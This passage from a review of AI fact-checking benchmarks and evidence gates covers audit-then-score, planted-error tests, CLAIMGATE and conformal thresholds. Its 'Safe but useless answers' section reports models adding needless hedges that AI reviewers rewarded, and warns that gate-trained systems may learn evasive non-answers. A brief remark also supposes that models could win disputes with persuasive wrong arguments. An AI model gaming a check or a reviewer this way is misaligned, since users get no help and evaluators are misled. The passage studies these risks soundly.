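| Persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores | Persistence was the primary factor, and motivation and age mattered little |

Creating ground truth this way takes little work, because someone only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, not work out everything that is true about resistance genes. The method fails if the original was already wrong and the change happens to correct it. Some of the legal briefs that Liu and colleagues altered, for instance, already contained lawyers' mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked every planted error by hand. When they later showed the specialists how they had made the hidden claims, the specialists accepted 99.3% of the verdicts.

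The hidden set also included genuine claims, so that a specialist couldn't pass by rejecting everything. The researchers chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic, and confirmed that the source supported them. The final test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, including 143 hidden claims, of which 120 have planted errors and 23 are genuine.

The specialists, working alone, judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They knew that the set contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the errors. Checking one claim can take hours, and the researchers noticed in a pilot study that attention fades over a long report. There were probably only about five specialists, since there were 15 reports at three each, so another group's score could be quite different.

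### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues concluded that an expert's first verdict shouldn't be final. Under their procedure, audit-then-score, a model judges every claim in the benchmark. If it disagrees with the answer key, it has to submit its verdict with evidence and reasoning. An auditor compares this case with the one for the existing verdict and changes the key if the new case is stronger. The model is then scored against the revised key.

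The specialists audited three AI agents in turn. The researchers told them that both the agents and the specialists' own earlier verdicts were sometimes wrong, but did not tell them how good each agent was.

| Round | Agent | Hidden claims judged correctly | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 7.7% |
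| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 5.7% |

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the whole report, searches for documents, and then returns to each one with detailed questions. The later rounds took less time because fewer verdicts were in dispute. In a simulation that audited three-quarters of the disputes, accuracy still reached 89.5%.

Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would score 84%, well above the 60.8%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contain planted errors. That person would be useless as a checker, since they would also reject every true claim. The total therefore depends heavily on how suspicious a specialist is, and very different performances can produce the same total.

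| Round | Total correct | If specialists accepted all 23 genuine claims | If they rejected as many genuine claims as the total allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 of 143 | They caught 64 of 120 planted errors (53%) | They caught 87 of 120 (73%) |
| 3 | 130 of 143 | They caught 107 of 120 (89%) | They caught all 120 but rejected 13 of 23 genuine claims |

Whatever the split, the specialists got much better at catching planted errors, from at most 73% to at least 89%. The totals can't show whether they also got better at recognising genuine claims or just became more suspicious of all claims. This matters because most claims in real reports are sound. In the test set, 27% of the claims other than the planted errors were unsupported. A hidden set with equal numbers of planted errors and genuine claims would be fairer, or the researchers could report a separate score for each.

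### Truth or persuasion

An auditor comparing two arguments may pick the more persuasive one rather than the correct one. Huang and colleagues published how often specialists changed their minds about the hidden claims. Converting those rates into numbers of claims gives totals that match the first audit.

| Specialist before the audit | Agent | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
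| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

If the specialists had always deferred to the agent, they would have been right about 104 claims, or 73%. They were right about 115, mainly because they kept their own verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong. This is good evidence that they did not just accept the agent's confident verdicts.

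This result is weaker evidence that the specialists could tell which answer was correct. They chose correctly in 51 of the 63 disputes, but if the disputes had the same mix of claims as the whole hidden set, an auditor who always sided with whoever answered "unsupported" would have been right in about 53. The agents were also trying to be accurate, and a model trained to win disputes might produce wrong arguments that are more persuasive.

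The last row of the table shows a different weakness. When the specialist and the agent made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to audit, so the mistake stayed in the key. Stronger agents later exposed some of these mistakes, but a mistake that every model shares with the experts would remain no matter how many rounds were run.

### Can a key that models revised still measure them?

On the finished benchmark, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 matches the key on 83.4% of the claims, compared with 69.1% for the best rival and 55.9% for SAFE. Going by the key, about 59% of the test claims are supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would do slightly better than SAFE. SAFE relies on search snippets, but the evidence for a technical claim is often spread through a whole paper.

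But DeepFact-Eval's output also shaped the key, since the specialists had adopted its arguments in two of the three audits. Most rival systems were never used to challenge the key's verdicts. Huang and colleagues skipped that step because no rival did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. This is a reasonable way to save expert time, but some of the rivals' apparent mistakes may be cases where an audit would have corrected the key. This alone is unlikely to explain the large gap over SAFE, though it could explain a gap of two or three points.

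The researchers recognise the risk that a key will drift towards the habits of the models that revise it, and they propose several safeguards:

- The hidden claims stay in the benchmark, so that a fall in accuracy on them reveals a worsening key.
- A new audit begins only if a model does better on the hidden claims than the current key does.
- Experts recheck the key once accepted changes exceed 5% of its verdicts.
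- Every release has a version number and a list of changes, and nobody should compare scores from different versions without rescoring the old answers.

The hidden claims are the most important of these, because no model's argument can change their verdicts. They work only while they stay hidden, and the original specialists have now seen them. Huang and colleagues also plan to continue until the key is right about all of them. A perfect score would show that the key contains no planted errors, but natural mistakes may be subtler, and nobody knows how many remain.

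The same caution applies to the researchers' checks of older benchmarks. On SciFact, which tests claims against scientific abstracts, DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from the answer key on 29 of 188 claims. For 12 of these, the abstract didn't justify the key's verdict. For example, one abstract reported no convincing link between common variants of the gene CHEK2 and breast cancer, but the key marked as true the claim that the gene "is not associated with breast cancer". A rare mutation of the gene does raise the risk. After a further review of the disputed claims, the researchers raised their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The errors they found are real, but they re-examined only the disagreements. Such a review can raise a model's score but not lower it, because it misses claims that the model and the key both got wrong.

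### Professional fact-checkers

Many data sets take their verdicts from journalists who check political claims for a living. *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021) lists several whose labels come from PolitiFact or Snopes, two American fact-checking sites. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that editors and reporters at PolitiFact agree on a rating together, and that a team of four reviews each statement at FactCheck.org.

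Fact-checkers appear to agree with one another more than physicians do when marking medical answers. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at Twitter posts to which several users replied with links to professional fact-checks. On average, 97.9% of the replies to a post matched the majority verdict. The figure was 83.1% for notes that ordinary users wrote through Twitter's own programme. The 97.9% figure probably overstates agreement between fact-checkers, since several replies may link to the same article. Only 6.3% of the posts with such replies had more than one, and posts that attract many fact-checks may be the most plainly false.

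Agreement is also easier when the only verdicts are "misleading" and "not misleading". PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "true" through "half true" to "pants on fire", and researchers have to decide how to count the middle ones. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), which covers 35,014 fact-checks, counts "half true" as false, while *DeClarE* (2018) counts it as true. A model could therefore give the same answer about the same claim and be right on one data set and wrong on the other, even though both took their verdict from PolitiFact.

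Fact-checkers also leave many political claims unrated. PolitiFact's published principles exclude opinions and allow for hyperbole, and its staff look for statements that seem misleading and that people are likely to repeat. They might rate "The wage rise cost 1,000 restaurant jobs", but not "the wage rise is a disgrace". Huang and colleagues similarly exclude value judgments, statements of intent and speculation from their benchmark. This selection is sensible, but it means that benchmarks based on fact-checkers' verdicts test models on claims that are both checkable and suspicious enough to attract a journalist. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles the routine statistics in a speech, or the many political statements that mix fact with opinion.

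### From a benchmark score to an unfamiliar claim

A checker's benchmark score, such as 87%, doesn't give the chance that a new claim it accepts is sound, because that chance also depends on how many of the claims it checks are unsound. DeepFact-Eval's best version, which uses GPT-5, accepts about 92% of the supported claims in its benchmark, and its published precision implies that it also accepts about 18% of the unsupported ones. Even if those rates held for other reports, an accepted claim would be less likely to be sound in a report with a larger share of unsound claims.

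| Report of 100 claims | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 sound, 10 unsound | 83 | 2 | 98% |
| 30 sound, 70 unsound | 28 | 13 | 68% |

Rates measured on a benchmark may not hold for other subjects, especially those with little published research, where both the checker and the people who wrote the answer key have less evidence to use. A benchmark score is good evidence that one checker is better than another on similar claims, but a hospital that wants to check summaries of its own treatment protocols can use the score only as a starting point.

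The hospital could measure the rates itself with little effort by planting errors. Its staff could take 100 sentences they know to be accurate, alter a dose, a date or a condition in half of them, and run the checker on all 100. If the checker accepted nine of the 50 altered sentences, its false acceptance rate would be 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 31%. The unaltered half would show how often it rejects a correct instruction. The staff would still have to choose alterations that resemble the mistakes their AI system makes, since a checker that detects a tenfold overdose may overlook an omitted exception.

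## Withholding claims that lack evidence

A hospital that has measured its checker's error rates still has to decide what its AI system should do with claims that fail the check. An evidence gate lets the system assert only the claims that pass. The gate can remove many false claims, but it also removes true ones, so developers have to decide how many true claims they are willing to lose.

### The parts of a gate

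Suppose an AI system answers a question about the state that raised its minimum wage to $14. The gate first splits the answer into claims it can check separately. It then searches for evidence on each claim and reaches a verdict, using a threshold for how strong the evidence must be. The system then asserts the claim, narrows it, flags it as doubtful or withholds it.

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict | Action |
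|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage is $14 an hour | The statute sets $14 | Supported | Assert |
| Every employer must pay it | The statute exempts firms with fewer than five workers | Partly supported | Narrow to firms with five or more workers |
| The rise reduced restaurant employment | One study found a fall and another found none | Mixed | Flag as disputed |
| Most restaurants plan to raise prices | None | Not settled | Withhold |

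To narrow a claim, the system has to identify how the claim goes beyond the evidence. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used for clinical quotations separates claims that overstate a point in the source from claims that add a point the source doesn't mention. If a guideline recommends a test and the claim says the test is compulsory, the system only has to soften the wording. If the claim adds how often to repeat the test, the system has to delete that detail or find another source for it.

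### CLAIMGATE

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for spoken claims about traffic law and allergies. The gate checks what people say in conversation, but the same design could also check what an AI system writes.

The system turns speech into text, picks out passages that seem to contain a claim, and retrieves the five most relevant rules. For traffic stops, the rules come from Florida and Texas statutes and from summaries of federal court rulings. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, restates the claim as a plain rule, selects one of the five retrieved rules or "none", and quotes the deciding words. It then marks the restated claim and the quoted rule as the same, different or unrelated. Ordinary code converts that mark into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". The model can't cite a rule outside the five, and if it selects none, the verdict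 is "not covered".

The researchers tested the gate on 141 traffic claims that they had written themselves and kept out of development. The published results imply these counts:

| Correct verdict | Gate: supported | Gate: contradicted | Gate: not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (66 claims) | 58 | 1 | 7 |
| Contradicted (59 claims) | 4 | 39 | 16 |
| Not covered (16 claims) | 0 | 0 | 16 |

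The gate classified 113 of 141 claims correctly (80.1%). Only five of its 28 errors were serious, meaning that it labeled a true claim false or a false claim true. In the other 23, it labeled a claim "not covered" when a rule did settle it, often because the search had missed that rule.

The same model made 20 serious errors without any retrieved rules. It made 13 when it had the rules but gave a verdict without first restating the claim, mostly by rejecting true claims that contained words such as "can't" or "only". Restating the claim first means the model doesn't have to work out a double negative while deciding on a verdict.

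Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to the best design. Showing the model ten rules instead of five raised accuracy to 85.1% but doubled the number of serious errors from five to ten. A model twice the size reached 83.0% accuracy and made 13 serious errors.

Some of the remaining errors look easy to fix. For example, the gate accepted a claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 mph while quoting a rule that sets it at 15 mph. A few lines of code could compare the two numbers.

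On 148 allergy claims, the gate was 87.8% accurate and made five serious errors, compared with 20 without retrieval. In both tests, the claims are tidier than real speech and may reflect the designers' blind spots. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for serious errors on the traffic claims runs from one to nine. No clinician has yet reviewed the allergy answers.

A separate experiment also favours letting code apply the final rule. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks the claims in research papers. When a language model applied the system's decision rules to evidence already collected, it labelled 12.4% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported. When code applied the same rules to the same evidence, the figure was 6.8%. The difference is partly due to the model being more lenient, since it also passed slightly more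 of the sound claims (80.9% against 77.6%).

### When the right authority is missing

CLAIMGATE's designers made "not covered" its default, but models that have to choose for themselves often pick a wrong source instead of abstaining. *Commit or Abstain?* tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The researcher removed the holding, which is the description of what the earlier case had decided. Models then had to choose the right holding from five candidates or answer that none fitted. For 1,670 passages, "none" was correct because a similar holding from another case had replaced the right one among the candidates.

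| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

The last two are decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev made the fewest wrong picks but also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings.

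Combining two models worked better. Gemini alone cited a wrong holding for 18.4% of the passages. This fell to 9.4% when the system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed. But the share of passages sent to a lawyer even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Per hundred passages, Gemini alone produces 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews, while the pair produces 9.4 and 12.7. The pair is therefore better if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. The ratio is probably much higher in most legal work, because a wrong citation can lead to a fine, while a review takes a lawyer a few minutes.

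The generative models ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones. The test also leaves out other ways authority can be missing, such as when a later court has overruled the case.

### How many true claims a gate withholds

An invented example shows how the losses add up. An AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, and it could cite a source for 560 of the true ones. The gate passes 90% of those 560, none of the true claims without a source, and 15% of the 200 false claims.

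| Kind of claim | Total | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a citable source | 560 | 504 | 56 |
| True, without one | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| False | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 534 | 466 |

The gate reduces the share of false claims a user sees from 20% to 5.6% (30 of 534), but it also withholds 296 true claims. These make up 64% of the 466 withheld claims, so a withheld claim is more likely to be true than false.

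A better checker has limited benefit because many true claims have no source to find. If it passed 98% of the true claims with a source and only 5% of the false ones, 1.8% of the released claims would be false. But the gate would still withhold 251 true claims, including the 240 that have no source.

Many gates score each claim and release it if the score reaches a threshold. Developers can set the threshold by conformal calibration. They start with n answers whose claims have already been marked as supported or unsupported, and record the highest score of any unsupported claim in each answer. They then sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a target probability of 1 − α that the gate withholds every unsupported claim in an answer, they set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 30 answers and a 90% target, 31 × 0.9 = 27.9, so the threshold is the 28th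 lowest score. If a new answer resembles the 30, its highest unsupported score is equally likely to fall in any of 31 positions among theirs, so it has a 28 in 31 chance, or about 90%, of falling below the threshold.

The guarantee fails if new answers differ from the marked ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones, and the share of answers without a false claim dropped well below the target.

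Even when the method works, it can leave users with very little information. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied it to models that could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna on 60 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Of those, answers with every claim supported |
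|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

At the 95% target, fewer than one question in five gets an answer, and about one in nine of those answers still contains an unsupported claim. The gate meets its target because an empty answer counts as fully supported. About 83% of answers are empty and another 15% contain only supported claims, for a total of 98%. A user should therefore ask for the figures in both columns, since neither can be inferred from the target alone.

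The losses were smaller on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where 51.2% of the answers kept some content at the same target. The scoring method probably made the losses larger than necessary. It measures how closely a claim resembles the retrieved text, and a claim with the wrong year resembles the text almost as closely as one with the right year.

### False claims with good sources

In 2024, a group of scientists posted research online about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* notes that their invented funders included the Galactic Triad. Chatbots later described the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three human researchers also took the posts as genuine and cited them in a paper in *Cureus*,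 a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. A gate that checked only for supporting sources would have let through the claim that bixonimania is real.

A gate can also check whether a source has been retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked up a random sample of retracted papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. OpenAlex held 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted, so a single lookup would catch nearly all of those it held. Yet later work cited 53% of the 397 a year or more after retraction.

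Models need to look up whether an article has been retracted because they can't reliably recall it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models about 161 high-profile retracted articles, and each wrongly classified more than 80% of them as not retracted. But a lookup can't identify a hoax that nobody has exposed yet, and many false findings are never retracted.

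### True claims without a source

Suppose a laboratory finds that a new additive makes its solar cells more efficient. If an AI assistant's gate accepts only published papers, the assistant can't report the result until it is published, even to the people who measured it. The gate would also block correct advice about off-label treatments that guidelines omit, and claims whose only source is missing from an incomplete registry.

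One remedy is to accept more kinds of evidence, such as the laboratory's own measurements. Another is to search again before giving up. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports an experiment with small models on artificial tasks, in which an automatic rule fetched the missing evidence whenever a model was about to answer without it. The rule corrected all 10 wrong answers and left the 11 lucky guesses unchanged. The evidence always existed in that experiment, so it was an easier case than the laboratory's unpublished result.

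As with a citation missing from a registry, a search that finds nothing doesn't refute the claim. The fact-checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore allow the verdict "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicts the claim.

### Conflicting evidence

Studies disagree about whether New Jersey's minimum wage rise reduced employment. A check that searches only for supporting evidence could approve either conclusion, depending on which study it found first.

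The obvious improvement is to search for evidence against a claim as well as for it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes returning a separate set of passages for each side. Yue and colleagues label a claim "questioned" when the two sides are equally strong, and show the reader the evidence for both.

Flagging claims that sources dispute works well when two respectable studies of the same event disagree. It is harder when a large trial conflicts with ten websites that copied one another, because somebody has to decide how much each source should count. A gate that flagged every disputed claim would flag the claim that vaccines are safe, since some sources deny it.

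### Reasoning that joins the claims

Consider the advice "You can take ibuprofen for the pain. Don't take it if you have kidney disease." If the gate finds a source for only the first sentence, it will release that sentence alone. The answer is then more dangerous than it would have been without the gate, even though every remaining claim has support.

Splitting can also let a bad argument through. "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "high blood pressure causes strokes" may each have an excellent source, but it doesn't follow that the drug prevents strokes. A gate that checks the two sentences separately never tests whether they support that conclusion. A gate that checks a conclusion by itself may also reject one that follows soundly from the evidence, because no document states it.

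Developers can deal with part of this by keeping a rule and its exceptions together. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law. The system's index links each section of the statute to its exceptions and cross-references, so it can retrieve them together. Evidence chained across several sections was still harder to verify than a single rule.

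### Predictions and value judgments

No source available today can settle whether unemployment will be above 5% in December. A gate might pass the claim if a bank has published the same forecast, but the forecast is evidence only of what the bank expects. The system can instead attribute the forecast to the bank or give its own probability, which evaluators can score later. For a value judgment, the gate can check only the factual reasons the system gives.

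### Safe but useless answers

If developers train a system to get its claims past a gate that withholds unsupported ones, it may learn to write safe statements that don't answer the question. For example, if a user asks whether a mole that has changed colour needs a doctor's attention, "Moles are common and vary in colour" would pass almost any gate but would not help the user.

The best evidence for this worry is indirect. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from old research papers. When asked only to polish the text, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had, but they added many more when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two doctoral students checked 60 of these additions against the full papers, and both judged 36 of them redundant.

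AI reviewers nevertheless rewarded the additions. When another model deleted the qualifications, the reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale, though part of that drop may be due to other content lost in the cuts. Four human readers found the revised paragraphs harder to read than versions that a model had only polished.

Both students identified 18 cases in which GPT-6-astra had retracted an author's claim, and they agreed that 13 of the retractions were warranted and one was unnecessary. A developer therefore shouldn't penalise all caution. It is better to score whether the filtered answer still resolves the user's question, as Chen and colleagues did.

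### Alternatives to withholding

A system could assert a doubtful claim with a stated level of confidence instead of withholding it. This preserves information that withholding would discard, but it helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that a model's internal activity indicated the strength of the evidence for a medical claim better than the grade the model gave when asked. A separate program could use those internal signals, but only if the developer has access to them.

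A system could also set different confidence thresholds for different stakes. Suppose asserting a false claim does k times as much harm as withholding a true one. If a claim has probability p of being true, the expected harm is k(1 − p) from asserting it and p from withholding it. The system should assert the claim if p is greater than k ÷ (k + 1). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful, 83% when k is 5, and 99% when k is 99, which might suit claims about drug doses.

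FactReview's moderate setting passes a claim only if at least two-thirds of the relevant checks find enough support for it, while its lenient setting requires only one. On the test papers, the lenient setting passed about 286 more sound claims than the moderate one and 110 more flawed or questionable ones. The lenient setting is therefore better only if passing a bad claim does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as withholding a good one.

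Labelling an inference is more useful than withholding it when the doubt is about a step in the reasoning. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) classifies evidence as observed, declared, inferred or missing. An answer about the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs could cite the court record for the date of judgment and the rule that sets the 60-day limit, then mark "your deadline is 30 June" as an inference. A strict gate would withhold the deadline, which the litigant needs to know, because no document states it. The label shows her lawyer which step to check, though the inference may still be wrong.

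Human review can handle all of these cases, but it takes time. In a trial with ten graduate students, those who had FactReview's report found 9.4 known problems per paper in about 25 minutes, while those without it found 5.6 in about 96 minutes. The comparison may overstate the system's benefit, because the annotators who compiled the known problems started from claims it had extracted. Faria and colleagues warn that people may mistake an answer that has passed a gate for an official determination.

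Reviewers' time is limited too. At two minutes per claim, reviewing the 466 withheld claims in the invented example would take more than 15 hours and could recover up to 296 true ones. Reviewing the 534 released claims would take nearly 18 hours and could remove at most 30 false ones. For claims about restaurant opening hours, reviewing the withheld claims is the better use of time. For drug doses, reviewing the released claims could well be better.
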